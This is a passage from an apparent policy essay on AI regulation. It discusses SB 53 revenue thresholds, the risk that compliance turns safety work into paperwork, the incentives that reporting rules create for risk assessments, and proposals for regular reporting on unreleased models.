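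Lawmakers can reduce this problem with thresholds. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue, although all frontier developers must publish a transparency report, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But a small company can still do a lot of damage. DeepSeek, for example, was not a large company when it left its users' chats in an open database.

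Rules can also turn safety work into paperwork. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines how companies could stay within the wording of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. For the same reason, Deng and colleagues urge policymakers to hold companies accountable for what they actually do rather than for following a procedure.

A badly designed rule can discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a company that has to report a danger only if a risk assessment reveals it. If the law doesn't set a minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do a weak one or none.

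There is also evidence that regulation makes companies put more into safety work. Deng and colleagues conclude from their review that companies that expect regulation can be pushed to build the capacity for responsible AI work, and they advise policymakers to use this. In the surveys and interviews described earlier, practitioners already tended to give privacy, which the law protects, more attention than other responsible AI concerns.

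None of this shows how much more companies would spend because of a new law, and all of that money could go to lawyers. But responsible AI specialists said in interviews that they had to persuade product managers to pay for work nobody required, and a law would address that problem. A specialist who can point to a legal duty has a much better chance of getting time in the schedule, especially if the duty applies before launch.

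Arnold and Llerena favour regular reports on unreleased models, with immediate notice of only the most severe incidents. METR has argued that regular reporting also avoids the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. Such reports would suit trials better than a single check at release, because a company would have to describe its safeguards every few months even if it never declared the product finished. The reports would still need a minimum standard and someone with the authority to check them.
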